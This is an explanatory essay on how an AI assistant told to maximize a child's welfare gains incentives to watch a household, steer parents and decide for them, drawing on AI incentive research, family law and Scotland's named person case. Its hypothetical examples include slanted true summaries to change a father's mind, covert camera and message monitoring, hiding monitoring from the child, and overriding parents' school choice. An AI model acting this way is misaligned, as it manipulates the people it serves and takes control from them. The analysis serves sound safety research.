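# AI assistants told to maximize a child's welfare: their incentive to gain influence over the family, and whether a serious-harm trigger limits it

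## The assistant, the family and the two instructions

A family AI assistant is a program that a household shares and that can act for its members as well as answer their questions. It may read the school's emails, keep the calendar, look through camera footage and order the groceries. What it does with that access depends heavily on the goal its makers or owners give it. One goal that seems natural is to maximize the child's welfare. Almost everything in a home affects that welfare, so an assistant with this goal could nearly always do a little better by learning more, persuading the parents, or settling a matter itself. A narrower instruction would let it act against the parents only when the child faces serious harm, but it is not obvious that this would keep the assistant's influence small.

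AI safety researchers study how capable systems behave when they pursue a goal, and some of their proofs and experiments apply here. In a similar debate about human decision-makers, scholars of medical ethics and family law have argued for half a century over whether a judge or doctor may overrule parents whenever something better for the child is available, or only to prevent harm. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument for a household, so the links between these two literatures are inferences.

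### The household

In this example, an eight-year-old girl lives with her two parents. The family's assistant has access to the calendar, the parents' messages, a kitchen camera and the shopping account. The parents are deciding whether to move her to another school. Her current school is all right. She has friends there but finds the math too easy. The other school has a better reputation for teaching and is forty minutes away by bus. Neither school would put her in danger, and sensible parents could choose either.

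Companies already sell this kind of access in late 2026. Amazon says its assistant, Alexa+, can turn school flyers into calendar entries, summarize emails from the kids' school, order groceries, and search Ring home camera footage for a particular moment. Alexa+ can also hold a reminder until a camera recognizes the family member it is meant for. In October, Amazon (2026) began shipping a speaker with a built-in camera that lets its owner check on the room from elsewhere. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, Nest cameras can provide written descriptions of recorded events, which can mention screaming or crying, and a summary every evening of the day at home. Only adult administrators can use these features. Google's *Gemini for Home* gives "What time did the kids get home?" as a sample question for its video search.

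Google also opened its experimental agent CC to families in September. Shane (2026), in *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*, says the aim is to cut the time they spend on logistics. Oberoi (2026), in *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern*, reports that up to six people can share CC, which has its own Google account and helps with forms, shopping lists and meal plans. Each member chooses what information it can access, according to Blake (2026) in *Google Turns CC Into a Family AI Agent*. Both companies present these products as help with chores and schedules. An instruction to look after a child's whole welfare is much broader, and is a hypothetical example of how somebody might set up such a system.

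### Agents, objectives and instrumental goals

Computer scientists and economists commonly use "agent" to mean anything that chooses its actions based on what it expects them to cause. Its objective is the measure it uses to rank the results. An assistant that compares possible acts by how much good each would do the girl, and chooses the best one, is an agent whose objective is her welfare. Saying that such an assistant "has a reason" to do something means only that the act raises its expected score. It doesn't imply feelings or ambitions. This description is idealized, since present-day assistants run on language models, which need not contain an explicit score. It fits them only to the extent that training and instructions make them behave this way.

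An agent rarely knows for certain what will happen, so it needs some way to score a gamble. The usual way is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that staying at her present school gives the girl a life worth 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Moving has a 0.7 chance of going well, which would be worth 80, and a 0.3 chance that she loses her friends and finds no new ones, which would be worth 40. Then:

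Expected value of moving = 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68

Expected value of staying = 60

An agent that maximizes expected welfare chooses the move, which scores 8 points higher, even though it has nearly a one-in-three chance of leaving her worse off.

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps with something else, as a commuter buys gas to get to work. For the assistant, getting a signature on the new school's enrollment form is an instrumental goal because 8 points depend on it. Changing the parents' opinion can become one too. If they lean toward staying, the assistant would value a change in their opinion at up to 8 points, and an objective that counts only the girl's welfare does not distinguish parents' opinions from paperwork.

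### The two instructions and the three channels

The welfare mandate is the instruction to make the child's life go as well as possible. The serious-harm trigger is a rule that lets the assistant override the parents only when the child faces serious harm. Overriding them means acting against their decision or making a decision in their place. For example, the assistant might send in an enrollment form that they had chosen not to send.

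The mandate gives the assistant a goal, while the trigger as worded only limits one sort of act and leaves open what the assistant aims at the rest of the time. A designer could turn the trigger into a goal too, by telling the assistant to make serious harm as unlikely as possible. But that would be a different instruction, and there is no reason to assume it would have the same effects.

An assistant can gain influence over a family by watching, persuading and deciding. In this household, these might look as follows.

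- **Watching.** Every afternoon the assistant goes through the kitchen footage to see how the girl looks when she comes in from school, and it keeps a tally of the bad days. Nobody asked it to.
- **Persuading.** The father asks for a summary of the two schools. The assistant puts the test results at the top and the forty-minute bus ride in the last line. Every statement in the summary is true.
- **Deciding.** The present school writes to ask whether the girl will be back in the fall. The assistant replies that she won't, and the parents learn of it after another child has taken the place.

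The reply to the school plainly overrides the parents. The slanted summary still leaves the choice with them, and the tally doesn't involve the choice at all, so a rule about overriding may not cover the summary or the tally.

It would also be hard to say when the family should object. A parent might be glad the assistant reported that the girl came home in tears on four days out of five, and might then ask for more such reports. In influence creep, an assistant gradually watches, persuades and decides more than the family asked it to, and each step can look like good service.

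### What "best for the child" means

The welfare mandate closely resembles the best-interests standard in law and medical ethics, which asks which option is best for the child. Diekema (2004) gives two well-known definitions of the standard in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock say that whoever decides must act "so as to promote maximally the good of the individual". The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress say that the decision-maker must weight the patient's various interests, subtract risks and costs, and choose the option with the highest net benefit. In practice, both definitions require the option with the greatest net benefit to the child.

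Taken literally, the best-interests standard is severe. Few people would hold parents to it, and Diekema observes that society does not require parents to send their children to the best elementary school. Taking children on a drive to get the driver's morning coffee exposes them to a small, measurable risk, so it is a mistake under the literal standard. Some defenders therefore read the standard more loosely. Loretta Kopelman, whom Diekema quotes, takes it to require a wise choice that keeps the child in focus and allows for how family members' lives are connected. Diekema replies that this is no longer a best-interests standard but some other threshold. The loose reading may work well enough for a human judge, but a program that maximizes a score will not make such allowances unless someone writes them into the score.

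The standard also has two separate uses, guiding parents' decisions and determining when outsiders should step in. Quist (2019), in *Pediatric Decision Making*, draws this distinction from Buchanan and Brock's model. A doctor can keep the two uses apart by recommending one treatment and accepting the parents' choice of another. The welfare mandate tends to blur them, because the assistant uses the same measure to judge the two schools and to count the parents' preference as a shortfall.

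Buchanan and Brock favor parents as decision-makers because parents know the most about the child's good and care the most about it. But they also hold that the parents' claim is "wholly dependent" on their tendency to choose in line with the child's welfare (quoted in Archard, Cave and Brierley, 2023, *How should we decide how to treat the child*). In the household with the assistant, parental authority would then last only as long as nothing else there judged the child's welfare better, and a system with months of footage and every email from the school might seem able to do so. Archard and colleagues argue, however, that knowing a child's moods, fears and preferences is different from knowing what is best for her. They direct the point at parents, but it applies just as well to an assistant with a tally of bad days.

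### Why the standard is indeterminate

The law professor Robert Mnookin argued in *Child-Custody Adjudication* (1975) that the best-interests standard is indeterminate, meaning that in most custody disputes it does not single out an answer. On his account, a rational judge choosing between two homes would have to list the possible outcomes of each placement, estimate the probability of each outcome, and assign it a utility, a number for how good it would be for the child. This is the same calculation as the one for the two schools, and Mnookin claims that nobody has the numbers it requires.

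The probabilities are missing because psychology has many competing theories of human behavior and none is generally accepted. In most custody cases, these theories don't support a confident prediction of the long-term effects on the child. Almost forty years later, Mnookin (2014) found in *Child Custody Revisited* that this was still true. The utilities are missing because people disagree about what a good childhood is. Many American states have tried to help by listing the factors a court should consider, but Mnookin cites the legal scholar Katharine Bartlett's finding that the lists include everything that could possibly matter, mostly in open-ended terms.

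Changing just one of these inputs can reverse the decision in the school example. If the chance that the move goes well is 0.45 instead of 0.7, the expected value of moving drops to 58, and staying is the better choice. Staying is also better if the chance remains 0.7 but a parent rates a friendless childhood at 10 instead of 40, because moving is then worth 59. More data about the girl might narrow down the probability, but no amount of data will show whether 10 or 40 is the right figure for loneliness.

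Progress in AI may narrow the first gap, in prediction, because a system that has followed a family for years may well come to forecast better than the experts of 1975 could. It does not narrow the second gap, in values, because Mnookin's point about values already assumes, for the sake of argument, that the predictions are accurate.

Indeterminacy doesn't hold a maximizer back either. Mnookin worries that a vague standard invites judges to go by gut feeling. In child-protection cases, where the state may take a child away from its parents, such a standard also gives social workers and courts too much discretion. An assistant under the welfare mandate is in a similar position. It needs a figure for loneliness before it can rank the schools, and that figure might come from its training, its maker's guidelines or a guess about what the parents would say. Whoever supplies the figure gains a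 say in where the girl goes to school.

### The harm threshold

The harm threshold lets outsiders override parents only to prevent serious harm to the child. Otherwise, the parents' decision stands, even if a better option for the child is available.

Diekema, who defends the threshold, attaches further conditions to it, and critics doubt that "harm" is any clearer than "best". One argument that it is clearer starts from Mnookin's point that some custody cases are easy because people agree about what is very bad for a child. If one home carries a substantial short-run risk of serious harm and the other does not, a judge can choose between them without a theory of how the child will develop over the next ten years. Similarly, nobody in the school example has to settle whether loneliness scores 10 or 40.

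Courts use both tests. In England and Wales, a court can place a child in local-authority care only if the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, "significant harm", but it decides disputes between parents and doctors over treatment according to the child's best interests. *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions* (Neefjes, 2023) quotes a judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that it is not the state's job to secure a child's optimal development against the parents' will. The court accepted that some children will be worse off because of their parents' decisions.

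*Harm isn't all you need* (Wilkinson and Nair, 2016) notes that the serious-harm test picks out only some of the choices that the welfare test does. A choice that carries a significant risk of serious harm can never be the best one for the child, but many choices that fall short of the best do no serious harm. The welfare mandate would therefore count the parents' choice as a shortfall in every case where the serious-harm trigger would permit the assistant to override them, and in many cases where it would not. In the school decision, for example, the parents give up 8 points by the assistant's reckoning if they keep the girl where she is, but she is perfectly safe there.

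## Why a welfare goal has no stopping point

When a parent asks the assistant to book the girl a dentist appointment, the task has an end point. The assistant's score could be 1 if she has an appointment and 0 if she doesn't. Once the clinic confirms, the score is 1, and changing the family's diet or opinions can't raise it. An assistant that maximizes its expected score might still gain by calling the clinic again to make sure, but only slightly.

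The welfare mandate, by contrast, still leaves room for improvement if the girl changes schools and her expected score rises from 60 to 68, since her diet and bedtime could be better. No real childhood reaches the scale's maximum of 100, and below that some further act can probably raise the expected score a little. Many of those acts involve decisions that belong to the parents, so it matters whether the goal gives the assistant a reason to influence the parents.

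### The household as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph with decision nodes for an agent's choices, utility nodes for its score, and structure nodes for everything else (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, *Agent Incentives*, 2021). An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Any other arrow shows that one thing directly affects another.

For the school question, three nodes are enough to start with:

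assistant's action → parents' decision → girl's welfare

The action might be the summary of the two schools that the father asked for. The summary affects which school the parents choose, and the school affects how the girl does. A fuller diagram would have a second arrow from the action directly to her welfare, because the assistant can also help with her homework. It would also have an arrow from the school's emails to the action, because the facts in them can have value of information, meaning that the assistant expects to do better if it learns them before acting. Neither arrow would change the path that runs through the parents.

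An instrumental control incentive is a reason to influence something as a means of raising the agent's score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path, which follows the arrows forward, runs from the agent's decision through that variable to the score. The parents' decision is on such a path. Their own school days also shape what they choose, but no arrow runs from the assistant to the past, so the assistant has no incentive to control those school days.

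The word "exactly" makes this two claims. The first is that there is no incentive without a path, whatever the numbers, because either the agent can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect the score. The second is that when there is a path, at least one set of numbers creates an incentive, which is all "admits" means.

An agent has an incentive to control a variable if its expected score would change when that variable alone responded as if the agent had done something else. The agent still takes its best action, and that action keeps all its other effects. In symbols, where U is the score, X is the variable and d is the alternative action, E[U with X responding to d] must differ from E[U] under every optimal policy.

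Suppose the best action by the welfare score is the slanted summary that plays down the bus ride. After reading it, the parents choose the move with probability 0.9. After an even-handed summary, the probability would be 0.4. Then:

Expected welfare with the slanted summary = 0.9 × 68 + 0.1 × 60 = 67.2

Expected welfare if the parents respond as if it were even-handed = 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 60 = 63.2

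The 4-point difference comes entirely through the parents' choice, so the assistant has a control incentive on that choice. The definition doesn't cover side effects. A year of such summaries may make the father less sure of his own judgment, but if this has no effect on the girl, the assistant has no incentive to cause it.

Everitt and colleagues describe a system that picks posts for a user and scores a point for every click. The posts can affect clicks by changing the user's opinions. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong feelings could raise the system's score. They propose instead scoring the system on the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, before any posts have changed them. This removes the incentive to influence those opinions. A designer could similarly score the family's assistant on how the girl would do if her parents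 chose as they would have without it. But that assistant would gain nothing by telling them about a faster bus they had overlooked, and it would no longer be working under the welfare mandate.

### Control the assistant doesn't have yet

A variable has value of control if being able to set it would let the agent score higher. The condition for this is looser. It requires only that a directed path run from the variable to the score after removing any information that an optimal agent would ignore. The agent's decision need not come before the variable.

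Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an earlier paper by much of the same group, that this looser notion overstates what drives an agent. For example, a chess program would always do better if its opponent resigned at once, even when the program cannot make that happen. They therefore introduced the narrower control incentive.

The looser notion is still useful in a household because parents keep changing what the assistant can affect. If the assistant doesn't yet have access to the shopping account, it can't do anything about the groceries, but they still have value of control because they affect the girl's diet, which affects her welfare. When the mother connects the account so that the assistant can reorder milk, she adds an arrow from its action to the groceries. This completes the path to the girl's welfare, so the diagram now admits a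 control incentive. The assistant's goal hasn't changed, but it now has a reason to leave out the cookies as well.

The girl's welfare depends on her father's working hours, how her parents get along, who lives next door and much else, so almost any new permission is likely to give an assistant with the welfare mandate at least one new incentive. An assistant whose only task is to make sure she has a dentist appointment could receive a new permission and have no use for it, because very few things affect that outcome. The welfare mandate can also give an assistant an incentive to seek new permissions. If it could foresee the better groceries, it would gain by suggesting that the mother connect the account. A group of results known as the power-seeking theorems concerns this kind of incentive in general.

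### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers single decisions, but one can treat the choice of a whole policy, such as a rule for how to behave all year, as one decision. Doing so hides the steps by which influence grows, and the result will also depend on the assistant's time horizon, or how far ahead it counts the girl's welfare. Someone also has to know the causal relationships to draw the diagram. These relationships change all the time in a family with a growing child, and Everitt and colleagues concede that such diagrams work poorly when they do.

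The biggest gap in the household argument is probably that it doesn't establish how strong the incentives are. The graph shows that an incentive is possible, but it can't be used to rank incentives. A path worth 4 points looks the same as one worth a thousandth of a point, and nobody would worry much about an assistant with only the second kind. Whether the incentives matter depends on how large the benefits and drawbacks of each attempt are.

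### Five decisions at two prices

Suppose the parents have five decisions to make, and the assistant estimates that it could improve each one. Improving the school decision is worth 9 points (the 8 from moving, plus 1 for settling it before the summer). Improving the girl's diet is worth 2, her bedtime 0.8, which friends come over 0.5, and how often she visits her grandparents 0.2. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity we assume that every attempt works.

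| Decision | Gain | Net gain if an attempt costs 1 | Net gain if an attempt costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 9 | 8 | 8.9 |
| Diet | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Bedtime | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Friends | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Visits | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

If each attempt carries a penalty of 1, only the school and the diet are worth influencing. If the penalty is 0.1, all five are. The goal and the family are the same in both columns, so only the penalty limits the assistant.

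Under the welfare mandate, harm from an intervention counts only if it lowers the girl's score. An argument at dinner counts if it upsets her. Her parents' annoyance doesn't count in itself, but it matters if they get fed up and disconnect the camera, because the assistant then loses a chance to help her later. An assistant that gets better at choosing its timing and wording will cause fewer arguments, so this harm is likely to shrink as these systems improve.

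The extra influence also does very little for the girl. Bedtime, friends and visits are three of the five decisions, but they account for only 1.5 of the 12.5 points available. As attempts take less effort, the assistant seeks influence over more of family life for smaller and smaller benefits to her.

Family law has a similar problem. Malloy (2026) argues in *Doctrinal Incoherence and the Harm Principle in Parental Medical Decision-Making* that the best-interests standard "lacks a limiting principle" when the state uses it to override parents, because virtually any parental decision can be recast as suboptimal. Malloy, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, criticizes two recent US Supreme Court decisions, on gender-affirming treatment for minors and on conversion therapy, and wants courts to use a harm threshold instead. Her point about the standard doesn't depend on her reading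 of the cases, which others will dispute.

Courts have a practical limit that an assistant already in the home would lack. Someone has to bring a case, which then takes lawyers and months of waiting, so even a judge with an unlimited standard will never hear about most everyday decisions, such as bedtimes. In the table's terms, an attempt by the state costs far more than 1.

### If welfare includes a family that runs itself

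A defender of the mandate could say that this treats welfare too narrowly. Parents get better at making decisions by making them, and a girl who watches her parents argue about schools and then settle the matter learns from it. If living in a family that makes its own decisions is part of a good childhood, an assistant that truly maximized her welfare would leave bedtime to her parents.

Counting family self-rule as part of the girl's welfare helps up to a point. Suppose every decision the assistant influences lowers her welfare by 0.6 points through lost self-rule, on top of the 0.1 for the attempt. With a total loss of 0.7, influencing decisions about friends and visits is no longer worthwhile, but influencing those about school, diet and bedtime still is. Self-rule has become one more thing to trade against the others, and a large enough improvement in her diet will outweigh it. A designer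 could give self-rule so much weight that nothing ever outweighs it, but then the parents would win every disagreement and the mandate would never change the outcome.

It is also unclear how the assistant would arrive at the 0.6. It can see on the kitchen camera whether the girl is tired, and it gets her test results by email, but it has no comparable measure of how well the family runs itself. If it estimates the loss at 0.05, the penalty falls to 0.15 and all five decisions are worth influencing again. These errors won't average out, because the assistant steps in where it thinks the loss is small, and it will tend to have underestimated the loss in those cases.

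Adding the family's autonomy to the score also gives the assistant a reason to influence whatever it uses to measure autonomy. If it measures autonomy by whether the parents feel in charge, it could score well by steering them so gently that they don't notice.

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) question measuring well-being on a single scale. They argue that representing a person's well-being as one utility function assumes that every part of a life fits on the same scale and that trading any part for another is acceptable in principle. They start from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are able to do and be. On this view, everyone has a claim to a basic minimum in each of several separate areas of life. London and Heidari also count unjustified paternalism as one way help can go wrong.

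A designer who took this view could set a minimum for the family's say over its own affairs and let no gain elsewhere justify going below it. That seems a better way to express what the defender of the welfare mandate cares about, but it means giving up the mandate. London and Heidari also say they do not currently intend anyone to automate compliance with their model, so it isn't a ready-made design.

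### What developers tell their assistants to do

Another fair objection is that no assistant on the market has welfare as its only goal. The published specifications of two leading developers support this, at least for their general-purpose models.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to make faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains another of the five values, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI as writing that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise considerations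 that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made.

A model that behaved this way could tell the father that his daughter finds the math too easy, ask if he had considered that, and then help with whichever school he picked. The Spec also tells the model to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. If a tired parent typed "just do whatever is best for her", the model presumably wouldn't take this as permission to enroll the girl in another school.

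*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's January 2026 document for its Claude models, tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview" and to give weight to their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". In this household, the user is the parent. The girl is what Anthropic calls a non-principal, a person whose interests Claude should consider but on whose behalf it isn't acting. This nearly reverses the welfare mandate, because Claude is supposed to help the parents and treat the child's welfare as one consideration among several. It still leaves some room for argument, because the choice of school is a decision about the girl's life as well as her parents'.

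The objection is right about the defaults, but companies that build on these models can change many of them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can alter. Mowshowitz points out that users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects. Anthropic lets companies adjust Claude's defaults within its usage policies, and it has some specialized models that don't fully fit the constitution. A start-up selling a parenting assistant could write something close to the welfare mandate into the model's instructions, and the model would have to weigh them against whatever its developer had trained into it.

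Training is not fully reliable either. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic says Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution's ideals.

Giving the child's welfare less weight would not remove the incentive. If it made up only a tenth of the assistant's score, the five gains would shrink to 0.9, 0.2, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. If influencing a decision took 0.1 off the score, school and diet would still be worth influencing, and if it took off only 0.01, all five would be. Neither company describes its model as adding up a weighted score, though. Both also ask their models to be honest and to respect people's own choices, and a model that had thoroughly learned to respect those choices would leave the school decision with the parents however easy it became to change their minds.

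## The incentive to watch the household

The girl has started to sleep badly, and the assistant could do more for her if it knew why. This gain is called the value of information, and it equals the best expected score an agent can get if it learns a fact before acting, minus the best it can get without learning it. Everitt and colleagues credit the definition to a 1966 paper by Howard.

### What a bedroom camera is worth

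Suppose there are two possible causes. With probability 0.6, light from the street keeps her awake (cause A). With probability 0.4, she is reading on a tablet under the covers (cause B). Thicker curtains would fix the first problem, and keeping the tablet out of her room would fix the second. The right remedy is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing, and for simplicity the assistant can try only one. Without more information, its best guess is the curtains. Then:

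Expected value of guessing = 0.6 × 10 = 6

Expected value with a camera that reveals the cause = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10

The camera is therefore worth 4 points. A fact has value to an agent only if it could change what the agent does, so all 4 points come from the cases in which she is on the tablet. In the other cases, the assistant would have picked the curtains anyway.

Real cameras make mistakes. If this one identifies the cause correctly 90% of the time, the assistant can expect 9 points, and all further sensors together can add at most 1. A second camera, equally accurate and with independent errors, adds only 0.18, because the assistant falls back on its original guess when the two disagree. A third adds 0.54, since it can break the tie. The gains therefore don't shrink steadily with each device, but after three cameras, further sensors can add at most 0.28 points. A microphone that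 is right 80% of the time would add nothing to the first camera, because its evidence could never outweigh the camera's.

An assistant whose only task was the girl's sleep would soon run out of uses for new sensors. An assistant with the welfare mandate could also use the same microphone to notice a cough, or a remark that math is boring. The microphone would be worthless only if it couldn't improve any decision the assistant might make about her. Most of these gains would be tiny, but using a microphone already in the house takes almost no effort. In this model, an extra observation also can't lower the assistant's best expected score, because the assistant can always ignore it.

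### Which facts are worth observing

The causal diagram that shows possible control incentives also shows which facts could be worth observing. The test covers only facts that the agent's decision doesn't affect. Such a fact can have value of information if, given the decision and everything else the agent already sees, it still carries information about a part of the score that the decision can influence. Otherwise it can't. As with control incentives, the diagram doesn't show how large that value is.

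*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the test with a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat to stay fit. Knowing how active the user is would help the system, but it can't observe that directly, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count adds nothing, because the system already has the count.

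But if the user hid the step count, the distance estimate would become useful because it would be the best evidence left. Similarly, if parents take the camera out of the bedroom, the tablet's activity log and the motion sensor in the hall become more valuable to the assistant. It still has the same reason to find out why the child sleeps badly, so it will turn to the next best source.

What an assistant observes can also give it reasons to watch more. A loud party next door is normally no evidence of whether the girl is ill. But once the assistant has seen her yawning at breakfast, a party would explain the yawning and make illness less likely, so the assistant has a reason to find out whether there was one before deciding whether to call the doctor.

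A family assistant makes many decisions, and a fact that is useless for one may help with a later one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives an equally exact test for diagrams with several decisions, as long as the agent can work out its best policy one decision at a time.

The test rules out very little information about the parents. Suppose the mother writes to her sister that she may lose her job. This could affect where the family lives next year, and therefore which school makes sense for the girl, so the assistant has a reason to read the message. The mother loses some privacy, but the assistant gives that loss no weight because it counts only the girl's welfare.

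A designer could account for the parents' privacy in the objective by subtracting, say, 3 points whenever the assistant reads a private message. The assistant would then read a message only if it expected to gain more than 3 points from it. Or the designer could put some sources off limits, as Google does when it lets each member of a family choose what CC can access. This seems to be the better protection because it doesn't depend on the assistant's estimate of what a message is worth. The assistant would still have a reason to ask for more access.

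### Scotland's named persons

When the Scottish government set out to promote the wellbeing of every child, it found that it needed far more information about families. The Children and Young People (Scotland) Act 2014 was to give every child a "named person", an official charged with promoting the child's wellbeing. Health boards would provide one for each preschooler, typically a health visitor, and local councils would provide one for most schoolchildren, typically a senior teacher. The official could advise the family, help it get services and raise concerns with other public bodies, but had no power to force help on anyone.

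Public bodies could already share information about a child at significant risk of harm, but the government wanted them to share lesser concerns too. *The Christian Institute and others v The Lord Advocate* (Hale, Reed and Hodge, 2016), the UK Supreme Court's judgment on the scheme, quotes the government's explanation that this was necessary "if a full picture of their wellbeing is to be put together".

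Under the Act, a public body had to pass on information if it considered the information likely to be relevant to the named person's work and thought the named person ought to have it. In deciding whether the named person ought to have it, the body had to consider the child's views where practicable, and the likely benefit to the child's wellbeing had to outweigh any likely harm to it. This comparison left out the parents' interests, just as the assistant's leaves out the mother's, though data-protection law still applied. The Act didn't define wellbeing but listed eight factors, including whether the child is "achieving" and "included". The judges found some of these factors notably vague.

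Four charities and three parents challenged the law. In July 2016 the five judges unanimously held that its information-sharing provisions were incompatible with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Any interference with that right must be "in accordance with the law", which means that people can find the rules and foresee their effects, and that the rules guard against arbitrary use. Staff would have had to read the Act alongside data-protection law and work out which prevailed. Nothing in the Act required them to tell parents that information was being shared. Officials could have passed on news of a teenager's pregnancy without the girl or her parents knowing.

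The judges also thought the test for sharing was too weak. They called relevance "a relatively low threshold", since a fact can be relevant and still matter very little. A score-maximizing assistant would apply a similarly low threshold to any fact it could get without effort.

But the court did not require officials to wait for a risk of serious harm. The challengers had argued that a named person needed either the parents' consent or a need to protect the child from significant harm. Hale and colleagues replied that this would leave less scope for early help, and they called the Act's aim "unquestionably legitimate and benign". They found that safeguards were missing: asking for the family's consent, warning them that officials might share what they said, and telling them afterwards, with exceptions where this could harm the child. They also foresaw that parents might feel obliged to accept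 help, and that officials might treat a refusal as evidence of risk. The case is therefore a good precedent for limiting how families are watched, but not for using a harm threshold as the limit.

The scheme's defenders made a serious argument that help often comes too late if nobody may speak up until a child is in danger. Swinney (2016), then deputy first minister, put this argument to the Scottish Parliament in *Statement on Named Person*. Highland, a council area in the north, had introduced named persons between 2008 and 2010. Referrals there to the children's reporter, the official who decides whether a child may need compulsory measures, fell from 2,335 in 2007 to 744 in 2013. Highland Council's *Scottish approach demonstrates real benefits for children* adds that Edinburgh University evaluators found improvements for children in two-thirds of a random sample of 97 reports.

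These results are encouraging, but they don't show that officials needed the lower bar. The fall in referrals comes from a before-and-after comparison in one area, and it could partly mean that staff were handling more cases themselves. Highland also achieved it before the 2014 Act, under the older rules on sharing information. Early help may depend less on routinely sharing information without the family's knowledge than the Act's drafters assumed.

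The government tried to repair the law with a new bill and a binding code of practice on sharing information. In 2018 it asked an expert group, the GIRFEC Practice Development Panel, to draft the code. (GIRFEC stands for "Getting it right for every child", Scotland's policy for children.) According to its final report, the panel went through several versions and also considered flow charts, which were impractical because they had to include so many factors. It concluded that a code was unlikely to be both legally authoritative and usable by families and staff. In September 2019 Swinney withdrew the bill and announced that the mandatory scheme would not happen.

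The *Children (Care and Justice) (Scotland) Act 2024* repealed the named person scheme, with effect from May 5, 2025. The scheme had never come into force, according to the Act's *Explanatory Notes* (2024). Named persons still exist as a voluntary service. The Scottish Government's *Getting it right for every child (GIRFEC)* guidance says that families do not have to accept their advice or support. The Scottish Government also says the service does not require anyone to share wellbeing information routinely without the family's knowledge.

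As in the household argument, the Scottish plan's shift from preventing harm to promoting wellbeing widened the range of information worth collecting, without anyone needing to want to spy on families. Preventing harm also requires some watching, because somebody has to notice it. An assistant would be harder to limit in other respects. A head teacher has hundreds of pupils and hears only what colleagues happen to notice, while the assistant has one family and a camera in the kitchen. Article 8 restrains public authorities, so it would not directly bind a product that the parents had bought themselves.

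### If being watched is bad for the girl

Growing up under a camera may itself be bad for a child, and a goal that covers her whole welfare should count that. The Supreme Court treated a child's privacy as an important interest of its own. It also cited the European Court of Human Rights' warning that patients may not seek treatment if they can't rely on confidentiality. CELCIS, a Scottish center for children's care, and three other children's organizations told lawmakers considering the 2014 Act that confidentiality is fundamentally important to children. A girl who knows the assistant reads her messages might not tell her best friend that someone at school is bullying her.

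The value-of-information calculation omits this harm because it adds an observation to the model and changes nothing else. To include the harm, the assistant would have to treat switching on a camera as an act with its own effects. The perfect bedroom camera was worth 4 points, so the assistant should leave it off if being filmed at night harms the girl by 5 points, but should still switch it on if the harm is 3. Someone has to estimate that harm, as with loneliness in the school decision. The objection is correct, though limited, and an assistant that counted the harm would watch her less.

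The assistant would also prefer to watch in ways that bother her less. Much of the harm probably comes from knowing or suspecting that she is being watched, and a tablet log is easier to forget than a camera above the bed. If the log lowers her score by 0.2 points and gives the assistant nearly as much information as the camera, the assistant will use the log. Her score may be higher if the assistant doesn't tell her about the monitoring when she is unlikely to find out.

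This protects the parents only by accident. Suppose the girl hates the kitchen camera, so the assistant switches it off while she is at the table. Her parents then also get a private dinner. Once she is asleep, filming the kitchen does her no harm, so the assistant has a reason to switch the camera back on and listen to her parents discuss the school.

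## The incentive to change the parents' minds

After a few weeks of conversations with the family, the assistant has learned where each parent stands on the new school. The mother is undecided, and the father objects to the forty-minute bus ride. As long as he objects, the girl will stay at her current school, where the assistant estimates her welfare is 8 points lower than it would be at the new one. As the causal diagram showed, a welfare goal can give the assistant a reason to change his mind. The strength of that reason depends largely on how far ahead the assistant looks.

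### When an AI can change what people want

Most methods for training AI systems treat people's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the AI's actions can change a person's "cognitive state", meaning the preferences, beliefs and emotions that determine how the person rates what the AI does.

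In their main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one at +100. The AI maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories totals 0 over two steps and 100 over three, and each further step adds another 100. The AI therefore does best at any horizon longer than two steps by converting Bob immediately and keeping him converted.

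Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states, where the AI can cause a one-way change from the first to the second. If the AI can get a higher average rating per step after the change than it ever could without it, and the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy causes the change. Any loss in ratings from causing the change happens only once, so it becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps.

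Short horizons also cause a problem. Clickbait gets a website more clicks today but makes users trust the site less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will use clickbait that a more far-sighted system may avoid.

Bob's ratings are also the AI's score, so his initial dislike lowers that score by 100 points. The household assistant has less to deter it from changing the father's mind, because his annoyance counts only if it affects the child's welfare.

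### Four months or ten years

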